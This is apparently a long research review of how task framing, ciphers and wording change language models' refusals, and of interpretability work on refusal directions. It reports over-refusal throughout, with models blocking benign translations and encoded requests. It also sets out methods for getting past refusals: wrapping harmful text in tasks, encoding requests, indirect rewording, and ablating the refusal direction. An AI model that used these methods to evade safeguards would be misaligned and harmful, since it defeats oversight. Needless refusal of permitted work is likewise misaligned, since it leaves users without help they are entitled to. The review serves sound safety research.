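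A low rate can also be misleading. The classifier detects harm, so it counts a garbled translation as safe, just as it does a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or failed to produce anything usable. Chu and colleagues asked Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are about the same size, to translate into Chinese, so some of their apparent caution may be an inability to do the task. This is less of a concern for the large commercial models, whose non-harmful answers in the audit study were mostly refusals.

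Llama 3 was also less cautious when the harmful passage came with harmless text. In a separate experiment with 94 hateful passages, human annotators judged the translations. Llama 3's harmful response rate was 29 percentage points higher when hateful text made up a tenth of the document than when it made up all of it, and GPT-4 Turbo's was 32 points higher. With one hateful passage among four harmless ones, Llama 3's rate was as high as 80%, depending on how the passages were arranged. Real documents usually mix harmful and harmless material, so the main test may understate how often models comply in ordinary use. This mixing also makes legitimate documents easier to process.

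In another experiment, telling a model to check the passage before starting the task sharply reduced harmful responses, so at least some of the compliance occurred because the model had not checked it.

### How much of the harmful output was new

For translation, polishing and summary, the flagged responses scored above 4.9 out of 5 for groundedness. If the score is roughly right, nearly everything harmful in those responses was already in the prompt. The 51.2% for translation then mostly measures how often models reproduce a harmful passage in another language, and doesn't show that they added harmful information from their own knowledge.

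Harmful responses to extension and explanation tasks scored 4.84 and 4.94, almost the same as translations, even though both tasks ask the model to contribute something. Perhaps the models mainly restated the passage at greater length. The score may also not be sensitive to additions that fit the passage. A small model, Mistral-7B, did the scoring, and it could easily miss one extra step in a set of instructions if the rest came from the source.

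GPT-5.2's harmful extensions had an average groundedness of 4.14, the lowest of any model on that task. Most of them may have contained a little new material, but the average would be the same if about a fifth scored 1, meaning they were almost entirely new, and the rest scored 5. GPT-5.2 produced about 480 harmful extensions, so a fifth would be around a hundred responses. Chu and colleagues do not report the spread of scores. Reading a sample of those extensions would give better evidence about uplift than the rest of the table does.

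The clearest sign of new harmful text comes from Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for posts in the style of a passage, it produced harmful ones for 41.4% of passages, or roughly 560 in total. Their groundedness was only 1.78, which indicates that they were mostly original. GPT-5.2 produced harmful posts for 5.2% of passages and Qwen3 for 2.1%. The study's text says that almost every model stayed below 1% on this task, but its own results contradict this.

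This is stronger evidence than the translation results that placing a harmful request inside a task can get it past a model's refusals. It isn't proof, because the study doesn't report whether Gemini would have refused a plain request for the same posts. The posts are also about an invented people, which may have made the request seem like fiction.

Several older models produced harmful posts more often when told to use only the text supplied than when told to draw on their own knowledge as well. Chu and colleagues tested both instructions by asking for posts based on the 94 hateful passages. GPT-4 Turbo's harmful response rate was 32 percentage points higher with the passage alone. The difference was 23 points for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful posts under either instruction.

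That pattern is mildly reassuring about exemptions for translation and similar tasks. If a model complies less when it has to supply harmful material itself, then relaxing refusals for work on the user's text need not expose the model's own knowledge. But when models did write harmful posts from their own knowledge, the posts contained new material and were much less grounded, typically scoring between 3.0 and 3.7.

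### Why the two studies rank translation differently

Fu and colleagues found that models carried out translation tasks least often and summarization tasks most often. Chu and colleagues found that translation had the highest harmful response rate, followed by summarization. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things.

Fu and colleagues counted how often a model did the task. Chu and colleagues counted how often the result was harmful, which is roughly

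harmful response rate = share of tasks carried out × share of those outputs that the classifier flags.

A faithful translation of the letter to the town council is still a threat, while a summary might only report that the writer threatens arson. So even if a model accepted both tasks equally often, its harmful response rate would probably be higher for translation.

This explains only part of the difference. When Fu and colleagues scored the outputs for harmfulness, summaries and translations both scored near the top. They asked for three-sentence summaries, whereas Chu and colleagues asked for a detailed list of points, which should keep even more of the original.

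The choice of models probably matters more. Llama models seem unusually reluctant to translate harmful text. Llama 2 refused translation more than any other task, and Maskey and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's rate of over-refusal was highest for translation. Qwen3 produced harmful output for 95.6% of passages when translating and 74.0% when summarising, so it must have refused very few translations. Training can also change how readily a model does one task, as extra translation training did for Llama-3.1-8B in *Translate, then Detect*.

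Fu and colleagues also tested Gemini Pro, an early Google model, on 100 documents. When they started a new conversation for each document, Gemini summarised 42 and translated 39, a difference that could easily be chance. When they ran all the documents in one long conversation, it summarised 28 and translated only 4. This larger gap seemed to confirm the result from Llama 2, but it probably arose because earlier refusals made later ones more likely, much as earlier compliance had made Llama 2 more compliant.

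Tasks therefore have no general ranking from safe to unsafe. A developer deciding whether to relax refusals for summary or translation would have to test the particular model in the kind of conversation its users will have. Counting refusals and harmful outputs separately would also help, since a single rate doesn't show whether a model refused or complied in milder words.

### What the tests leave out

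A language model wrote the passages in the 2026 study, and people might paste in something quite different. To test whether this matters, Chu and colleagues compared 184 harmful posts from 4chan, a web forum known for extreme content, with versions rewritten by an uncensored model. The results were nearly identical. GPT-5.2, for instance, averaged 3.27 harmful responses out of nine for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones. This shows that machine-written phrasing makes little difference, but not that the main set resembles real misuse, because those passages were written from scratch.

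The narrow range of subjects is a bigger gap. About 43% of the passages concern self-harm, and the rest are sexual, hateful, harassing or violent. No category is specifically about hacking, drugs or weapons, although some violent passages may touch on them. The set therefore largely lacks the texts that a model has the best case for refusing to translate, such as detailed instructions for mass-casualty weapons. Fu and colleagues' documents include more criminal instructions, but Llama 2 is far too old to indicate how a current model would treat them.

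The same classifier chose the passages and judged the responses, which penalises faithful reproduction. It also discarded 1,143 of the original answers, some of which may have been harmful in ways it doesn't detect. Its labels differ from human annotators' on about one response in five, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the ranking of those two models is unreliable.

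Neither study includes harmless passages for comparison, so a low harmful response rate could mean that a model recognises harmful text or that it refuses to translate almost anything alarming. Llama-3.1-8B often refuses legitimate translations, which suggests that such broad refusals partly explain low rates in that family of models.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, show how to separate the two. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

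*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d′* means the model is better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and a higher *c* means it is less willing to refuse any request, safe or unsafe. The researchers gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of standing instruction, including one to treat harmful text as data to be classified or transformed. The instructions changed *c* much more than *d′*. The average *c* was 0.30 under instructions that emphasised refusing and 0.55 under those that emphasised answering.

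For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, close to the averages in that study, this change would reduce refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74% and refusals of safe ones from about 7% to 4%. So changing the instruction makes the model more useful but also less safe. These numbers don't apply to task exemptions, because the model was supposed to answer or refuse the requests, not translate them. But the same calculation would work for passages inside a task if someone added harmless ones to the test.

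The most important missing comparison is with direct requests. To show that a task frame gets around refusal, a study has to show that the model refuses the same help when asked plainly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this for changes of wording. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of 647 requests (1.9%) when researchers put them bluntly and 340 (52.6%) when they put the same requests indirectly. For 297 of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form and answered in a softer one, two independent graders both judged at least one answer harmful by the standard of the original request. Because the underlying request stayed the same, the difference must come from the wording.

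Chu and colleagues could have run a similar comparison with little extra work, by asking each model to directly answer the 500 questions they already had behind their passages. If GPT-5.2 refused a question but supplied a missing part of the answer when extending a related passage, that would be good evidence of laundering. If it also answered the question when asked directly, the task frame would have made no difference.

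The nearest substitute is a rough comparison with the standard safety tests in XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*. GPT-5.2 behaved safely on those tests 91.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 88.1%, so they were unsafe about 8% and 12% of the time, compared with 35.5% and 38.9% on passages inside tasks. But the standard tests use different material and include questions about social bias, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from putting text inside a task.

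Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on the leading models of late 2026, and Chu and colleagues tested no Claude model. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with only 28 to 30 requests each, none of which asked for a translation or summary of a harmful passage. The closest evidence on fairly recent models is from *Internal Safety Collapse in Frontier Large Language Models* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which found that professional tasks led GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 to produce new harmful content, with worst-case failure rates averaging 95.3%. The models supplied that content themselves, so an exemption that covers only work on the user's own text would not permit it.

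## Do encoded requests get through for the same reason?

The reason is only partly the same. A model that translates a harmful passage can read every word of it, whereas a request written in a cipher or another code hides the words that usually lead to a refusal. Such requests got past early models mainly because those models had learned to read codes but not to refuse harmful requests written in them. Some small models now make the opposite mistake, refusing harmless encoded requests almost as often as harmful ones.

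### Decoding a text and answering it

If a town council clerk receives a note in cipher and asks a model to decode it, the model should return the decoded text, even if it is a threat.

Suppose someone encodes a question about how to burn down a building without being caught. As with a translated question, decoding it only gives the user back what they wrote. If the model answers it, the user gets advice from the model's own knowledge. The encoding opens a laundering channel in the full sense when the model answers a question it would have refused in plain English, but not when it only decodes the question.

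Decoding a text that somebody else encoded can still give the user dangerous information, but that information comes from the text itself, as it does in translation. Decoding is easier to check than translation because a sentence usually has only one correct decoding but many acceptable translations. An application that has the encoding scheme can encode the output again and compare it with the input, and the two won't match if the model answered the hidden question instead of decoding it.

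### How capability can outrun safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the problem *mismatched generalisation*. A model first learns from a huge body of text that includes codes, rare languages and odd formats. Its safety training uses far fewer examples, mostly in ordinary language. The model can therefore follow instructions in formats where it has never learned to refuse.

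The researchers tested this with 32 harmful requests in a standard computer encoding. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 11 of them, compared with one when the requests were in plain English. Its greater capability made it more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered only one of the encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 29 of them, usually because it couldn't understand the request.

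A simple formula shows why this vulnerability can rise and then fall as models improve. Let *r* be the share of encoded harmful requests that a model can read, and *s* the share of those that it refuses. If it answers the rest, then

share answered = *r* × (1 − *s*).

To take invented numbers, a weak model that reads 5% of the requests can answer at most 5%, even if it never refuses. If a better model reads 90% and refuses half of those, it answers 45%. If a model reads 99% and refuses 95% of those, it is back to answering about 5%, but nothing guarantees that refusals will rise this way. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not be enough, because a model can get better at reading requests without refusing a larger share of those it reads. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a simple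 filter that can't read a code can't recognise a harmful request written in it.

A milder version of the same mismatch may occur with tasks in plain language, if safety training contains few harmful texts presented for summary or translation. But the model can at least read the harmful words in those tasks, which may be why telling models to check a passage first helped so much in the experiment by Chu and colleagues. The same instruction would do little for a model that can't read the code.

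### Which codes models could read

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) measured the first part of the formula, the ability to read encoded text. They encoded 501 harmless texts by nine methods, from Morse code to modern encryption, and asked seven models to recover the originals.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered at least 90% of the texts for three of the easiest methods. For the other six, no model recovered more than 3%. Familiarity seemed to matter as much as difficulty. GPT-4o recovered 90% of texts in a well-known letter-substitution cipher after seeing one worked example, but only 17% in a similar cipher that is rarer online. The smaller o4-mini, which reasons at length before replying, recovered 88% in the rarer cipher.

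The rate of exact recovery understates how much a model understands. GPT-4o-mini decoded only 28% of texts in the rarer cipher exactly, but its outputs scored 0.68 for similarity to the originals, compared with about 0.19 for random guesses. One typical error turned "patients" into "patience". Such a model might understand enough of a question to answer it but miss the word that would have made it refuse. Maskey and colleagues therefore want safeguards to cover partly understood text as well.

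Some wrong decodings were fluent but made up. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded a sentence about the discovery of a gene-editing tool as one about the construction of a "blue box". Decoding can therefore add material that was not in the original text, even when the model isn't answering anything.

Those limits are already out of date. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five newer models on 191 tasks involving real cryptographic designs, and the models solved a large majority of the tasks in the easier tier. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each found a previously unreported attack that recovers the full secret key of one design. Such models can probably solve ordinary classical ciphers with little difficulty.

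### Refusing an instruction and generating safely

Besides reading a code, a model has to respond safely to what it reads. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) distinguishes the ability to reject a harmful instruction hidden in code from the ability to avoid harmful output even when the instruction, such as "decrypt this", is harmless. The paper's ideal model would recognise that the text is harmful, carry on decoding, and take care over what it produces.

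They asked five models to decrypt 78 benign texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful responses, using the same nine encryption methods for all three sets. The table shows how often the models recovered the text exactly, averaged over the four easiest methods.

| Model | Benign texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
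| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The researchers treat the gap between the benign and harmful columns as a sign of refusal, but small mistakes can also produce a gap. A second score helps distinguish the two because it measures overlap in wording, so a nearly correct text still scores high. In the well-known cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% on benign texts to 64% on harmful instructions, and its overlap score fell almost equally, from 1.00 to 0.65. This pattern is consistent with Claude refusing about a third of the instructions outright. In the rarer cipher, its exact matches fell from 90% to 58% but its overlap fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so most of the missing matches were probably small mistakes. GPT-4o's overlap in the well-known cipher fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, which suggests that it decoded nearly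 everything.

Maskey and colleagues count refusing to decode a harmful instruction as over-refusal, which fits the distinction between decoding and answering. They also want models to suppress harmful responses when decoding them. But the responses in their test, like the example printed in *SafeConstellations*, are only short opening lines, so refusing to decode one also looks like over-refusal. A better test would use full instructions that somebody else had encoded.

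The experiment also doesn't show how often a model that has decoded a harmful question then answers it. For that, the researchers cite earlier papers on cipher attacks, which reported success rates of up to 88% against GPT models of the time.

Adding a separate filter to GPT-4o made almost no difference when the filter checked only the encrypted input. The filter was Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. When it checked the output, exact recovery of harmful instructions in the well-known cipher fell from 76% to 7%, while recovery of benign texts stayed at about 90%. The filter could recognise harm once the text was in plain English, but it also blocked the harmless decoding of questions.

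### Refusing everything in code

A model that refuses many encoded requests may only be reacting to their format. In *SafeConstellations*, Qwen1.5-7B refused 63% of decryption tasks, while Llama-3.1-8B refused almost none. The paper suggests that most models rarely refuse these tasks because they were trained on little encrypted text and don't associate it with harm, while Qwen may be reacting to surface cues.

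That explanation is hard to test with their data because all 246 decryption prompts hide harmful text. Without encoded harmless texts, we can't tell whether Qwen noticed the harm. It may not have been able to read the texts at all, given that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model recovered almost nothing in the cryptanalysis benchmark. The 63% figure also seems to come from only about 30 prompts, since Qwen over-refused just 22 prompts in the whole test set. Even so, the contrast with Llama is too large to be chance.

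Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They gave four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching subjects. They presented each request in plain text and in an encoding that the models could mostly read. The encoded version was placed in a template, a standard prompt that describes the text as encoded and includes an instruction to work with it. A third version used the same template with ordinary text. The table gives the refusal rates.

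| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, benign | Template only, harmful | Template only, benign | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 10% | 99% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 11% | 92% | 12% | 88% | 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 96% | 16% | 98% | 46% | 93% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 1% | 60% | 12% | 91% | 64% |

Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from benign ones, mostly because of the template. Even without encoding, the template raised its refusals of benign requests from 10% to 83%. With Qwen2.5, the template made no real difference, and the encoding caused the extra refusals. All four models would appear safe in a test that used only harmful encoded requests, because it would not measure refusals of benign ones.

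Llama's 99% refusal rate contrasts with its results on the decryption tasks in *SafeConstellations*, where it refused almost none. The comparison is loose because the texts and encodings differed, but the effect of the template alone suggests that how someone asks a model to handle coded text can matter more than the code. This is another case of task-conditioned refusal, and here it looks like a mistake, because adding the template didn't make the benign requests harmful.

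A second encoding gave different results. Tülu, Llama and Qwen2.5 could read it, but Tülu refused only 44% of the harmful requests and Llama 59%, far below their rates in plain text. Qwen2.5 still refused 86% of the harmful requests and only 9% of the benign ones. Mistral couldn't read the encoding and refused everything. The same model can therefore be too strict with one encoding and too lax with another, and a single refusal rate for all encoded requests would hide both problems.

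We don't know how many of the requests that Tülu and Llama accepted led to harmful answers. In some replies, the models may only have decoded the question. Zhang and colleagues left out attack success rates because their automated judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain, benign prompts as successful jailbreaks.

They also tested Tülu at three stages of its training, which included examples meant to reduce over-refusal. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of benign requests in the first encoding fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%. Training on ordinary prompts therefore made the model better at telling harmful encoded requests from benign ones, although it remained much worse at this than in plain text.

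### Where the weakness stands now

A stronger model can in principle decode a request, recognise the harm and refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an early example. OpenAI had taught its o1 model the text of its safety rules and trained it to reason about them before replying. A user then asked how to avoid the police, using a cipher that GPT-4 had mostly been unable to follow in 2023. o1 decoded the question in its reasoning, identified the encoding as an attempt to get round the rules, and refused. This is a single example that OpenAI chose, but the company also found that the method generalised well to situations outside the safety training.

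Later research casts some doubt on how much the reasoning contributes. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the start of a model's reasoning already strongly indicates whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often changes little. A model has to decode an encoded request before it can respond to its content. If its decision is mostly settled before then, it must be responding largely to the format, which could produce the blanket refusals that Zhang and colleagues found in much smaller models.

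Developers' overall results have improved. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell by about four fifths. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to most single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Neither result is specific to encoded requests, so a model could do well on average and still be weak against a particular code.

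As models become more capable, they can also use more codes. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Gemini 3 and recent GPT-5 models can communicate in ciphers in which GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced only gibberish, and that attackers can exploit this ability. A developer who exempts decoding from refusal would therefore need to repeat the safety tests for each new model, including on codes that the previous one couldn't read.

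## Why does the task change what a model refuses?

As a model reads a prompt, it computes numbers that determine whether it refuses. Every part of the prompt affects these numbers, including the task. Researchers have found a pattern in the numbers that produces refusals in many openly available models, and removing it stops most refusals. They know much less about why an ordinary translation or keyword task triggers a refusal when the text is harmless.

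### The refusal direction

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token of a prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token and updates them in 32 successive layers. The list reflects only the token itself at first, and each layer adds information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next word. When a model starts a refusal with "Sorry", something in those activations must have made that word likely.

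Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so they can measure how far apart two prompts are and in which direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this to look for a consistent difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They ran 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones through each model, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

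*r* = *m*(harmful) − *m*(harmless)

Here *m* is a group's average activation at a particular layer and token. The result, called a difference in means, is an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues calculated an arrow for every layer and for several tokens at the end of the prompt, then used other prompts to pick the one that controlled refusals best while changing little else. The direction of that arrow is the *refusal direction*.

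To remove it, they first shrink *r* to length 1, which gives *r̂*. Then they replace every activation *h* with

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

The product *h* · *r̂* measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much.

Suppose a model had only two dimensions, with harmful prompts averaging (6, 5) and harmless ones (2, 2). Then *r* is (4, 3), which has length 5, so *r̂* is (0.8, 0.6). A new harmful prompt at (7, 4) extends 7 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8 units along the refusal direction. Subtracting 8 × (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.6, −0.8). A harmless prompt at (3, 1) extends only 3 units along it, and subtracting 3 × (0.8, 0.6) also leaves (0.6, −0.8). The two prompts are now at the same point. In a real model they would still differ in thousands of other dimensions, which would still represent what each user wants, but the signal that led the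 model to refuse one of them would be gone.

Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refused far fewer when the direction was removed. Adding the direction to the activations of harmless prompts increased refusals. For example, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

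This evidence is causal, because changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show what the direction represents. The two groups of prompts differed both in how harmful they were and in whether the model refused them, so the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal, or both.

In some models, the text around a request can still produce refusals after the refusal direction has been removed. In one test with the direction permanently removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of harmful prompts when it had its default standing instructions, which include safety guidelines, and to 79.9% without them. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% with its default instructions and 74.8% without them.

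### Refused translations look like other translations

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B to find out whether over-refusals and harmful-refusals have the same internal cause. They calculated two arrows. The harmful-refusal arrow runs from harmless prompts the model answered to harmful prompts it refused. The over-refusal arrow runs from benign tasks it answered to benign tasks it refused.

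They found that activations in the middle layers group mainly by task. To measure this they used the silhouette score, which compares a point's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the nearest other group, *b*. When *a* is the smaller,

silhouette = 1 − *a*/*b*

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap. Llama's prompts scored 0.45 at layer 12 when grouped by task, so a typical prompt was only a little over half as far from its own group as from the nearest other group. When the researchers grouped the prompts within each task into refused and answered, the score never rose above 0.17, so a typical prompt was more than four fifths as far from its own group as from the other.

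A refused translation therefore looks much more like an answered translation than like a refused sentiment task. At layer 12, with all twelve frames included, the centres of the refused and answered groups within a task were about half as far apart as the centres of different tasks. Maskey and colleagues conclude that an over-refusal is a small shift within a task's cluster, not a move to a refusal region shared by all tasks.

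Some of the clustering by task comes from the test's design. Every prompt for a given task uses the same instruction, so the prompts share many words, and a simple classifier could identify the task from the first layer. The clusters get sharper up to layer 12, which suggests that the model is doing more than copying the words forward. Using several wordings of each instruction would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of its template.

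Refused and answered prompts within a task are close together, which is also unsurprising because both groups are benign and share the same instruction. The harmful-refusal arrow, by contrast, connects prompts that differ in subject as well.

### Do over-refusals share one direction?

If over-refusals had a single cause, the arrows for translation and keywords should point the same way. For each of three models, Maskey and colleagues calculated a separate arrow for each task and measured how much of the whole set one best-fitting direction could capture.

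| Model | Harmful-refusal captured | Over-refusal captured | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% | 6.2 |

A single direction fits harmful-refusals fairly well in all three models. The claim that over-refusals don't share one is convincing only for Llama. In Qwen and Gemma, a single direction fits over-refusals almost as well as it fits harmful-refusals. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their over-refusal finding as established on Llama and weaker on the other two.

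Even on Llama, where the figure is 46.9%, the arrows for different tasks have a good deal in common. If they had no overlap, meaning six arrows of equal length all at right angles to each other, the figure would be about 17%.

Small samples could account for some of Llama's gap as well. Of the six tasks with more than a handful of over-refusals, only keywords had more than 18, while four of the six had at least 56 harmful-refusals. An average of a dozen prompts contains a lot of random error, and that error points in a different direction for each task, which makes the arrows look less alike than they are. Repeatedly drawing equal numbers of prompts from each task would show how much of the gap remains.

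The paper also compares the overall over-refusal arrow with the harmful-refusal arrow by their cosine, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For Llama it reports very different values in different places, because it measures them on different prompts:

- On the original set of five tasks, the cosine is 0.41 at layer 17 in one version of the paper and 0.47 in another. All 48 over-refusals in this set come from translation and sentiment analysis.
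- On the larger set of twelve tasks, it is 0.67, at a layer that the appendix doesn't specify. Two thirds of the over-refusals in this set come from the keyword task.

Both values can be right, because Llama's over-refusals on keywords may resemble harmful-refusals more than its over-refusals on translation do. The choice of layer could also matter. In Gemma, the cosine is 0.90, so the two kinds of refusal are nearly the same.

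Removing the harmful-refusal direction leaves √(1 − cosine²) of the over-refusal arrow's length, or about 91% for a cosine of 0.41, 74% for 0.67 and 44% for 0.90. On the five-task set, removing the direction therefore hardly shortens the arrow.

### What happens when researchers intervene

When Maskey and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25% and harmful-refusals fell from 65% to 20%. Judging by the geometry, over-refusals should have changed little, because most of the over-refusal direction remained. The part that the two directions share must have a large effect on behaviour, so distances and angles are a poor guide to what causes a refusal.

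The result still supports the paper's practical conclusion. Removing the direction for every prompt eliminates more correct refusals than mistaken ones, which makes it a poor choice for anyone worried about misuse. Maskey and colleagues therefore prefer to steer each task separately.

They also looked for a single component that makes the model refuse. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The researchers took a prompt that the model had refused and replaced one head's output with the output from a prompt the model had answered. No replacement reliably turned refusals into answers, and on sentiment tasks none ever did. They infer that many parts of the model contribute to the decision. But they used only a handful of prompt pairs for each task, so the test could have missed a head that matters in a minority of cases.

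A classifier can separate two groups by a model's activations without revealing much about why the model refuses. Maskey and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell over-refusals from harmful-refusals by their activations, and it was highly accurate from the first layer. They take this to mean that the model encodes whether a refusal is correct almost from the start. But the first layer has barely begun to combine words into meanings. The harmless and harmful texts also came from different collections, so the classifier may have been picking up differences in vocabulary. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found that three forms of the same prompts were also separable at layer 1, but that the activations became closely associated with refusal only in later layers. It concluded that separation alone cannot explain refusal.

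*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 groups, including those made for safety, because the model lacked an ability, or because the request was unclear. Each group had its own direction, yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The groups were based on reasons for refusing rather than tasks, so this result doesn't refute the account by Maskey and colleagues. But finding a separate direction for translation isn't enough to show that developers can reduce refusals of translation requests without side effects.

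*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) comes closest to a causal test of framing. It added neutral instructions to harmful requests and found that models of several types and sizes refused less often. In a closer examination of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, a refusal arrow calculated from prompts without the extra instructions did not restore refusals when the instructions were present, but arrows related to the instructions rather than to refusal did.

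That is good evidence that an instruction can change how refusal works inside a model, not just raise or lower it by a fixed amount. It fits the idea that a direction found under one task may not work under another. But the detailed result comes from one model with 1.7 billion parameters, and adding a neutral instruction to a harmful request differs from presenting a harmful text as part of a task.

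### A model can register harm and still not refuse

The prompts a model refuses are usually harmful, so the refusal direction might actually represent harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by including harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused.

At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for prompts that the model handled wrongly grouped by content, so a harmful request that the model answered sat closer to other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers that signal the start of a chat model's reply, the activations grouped by behaviour, so the same request sat closer to harmless requests that the model answered.

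This gives two arrows, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Adding either arrow to a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so the researchers needed another test to tell the two apart. They described what a user wanted and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm.

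In this test, "Certainly" means that a request is harmful and "No" means that it is harmless. For a user who wants to bake a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result alone is weak evidence that the refusal direction doesn't represent harm, because refusals also tend to contain words like "No". The bomb-making request is more informative. The model normally answers "Certainly" to it, and adding the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No". A direction that represented harm should have pushed it towards "Certainly".

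A LessWrong reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may mainly produce words of refusal, and left open whether models have any deeper representation of declining. If they don't, refusing a harmless prompt could be more like a verbal habit than a mistaken judgment about danger. That would fit the finding that, at the end of the instruction, the model represented the refused harmless prompts as harmless.

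A task's framing could change refusals by altering whether the model detects harm, or by weakening the link between detection and refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the second pattern in some jailbreak prompts, where the harmfulness signal stayed strong while the refusal signal dropped. *HARC* (2026) tries to repair that weak link by training models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions go together.

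Chu and colleagues suspect that models often translate harmful passages without noticing what they contain. When they told models to check hateful passages before translating them, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the rates of five other models fell below 5%. The models' actions also matched their own judgments of the text more than 93% of the time.

The experiment shows a causal effect, since only the added instruction changed, but it supports both explanations about equally well. Asking for a check might make a model detect the harm, or act on harm it had already detected. Measuring the harmfulness direction while a model translates such a passage, without being asked for a check, would help decide between them.

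A direction that seems to detect harm may instead be detecting which word or punctuation mark came last. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) calculated a harm direction from the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of that token explained the readings. Wrapped requests can avoid this problem because many task frames put the carried text in quotation marks at the end. The last token is then the same whether the text is a recipe or a threat, so any difference in the readings must come from the text before it.

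### What safety training may have left out

The task may change what a model refuses because safety training seldom covers harmful text inside ordinary tasks. Chu and colleagues read 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human preferences between model replies that Anthropic released in 2022, and found no case resembling translation. If this explanation is right, harmful text inside an ordinary task is like the encoded requests that Wei and colleagues studied, in that both take a form that safety training hardly covered.

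Finding none in 500 samples suggests such cases are rare but doesn't rule them out. If the samples were random, the true share could still be as high as about 0.6%, or roughly a thousand examples in a collection of about 170,000. Models can learn a good deal from that many. The companies behind GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also train on private data that may be quite different.

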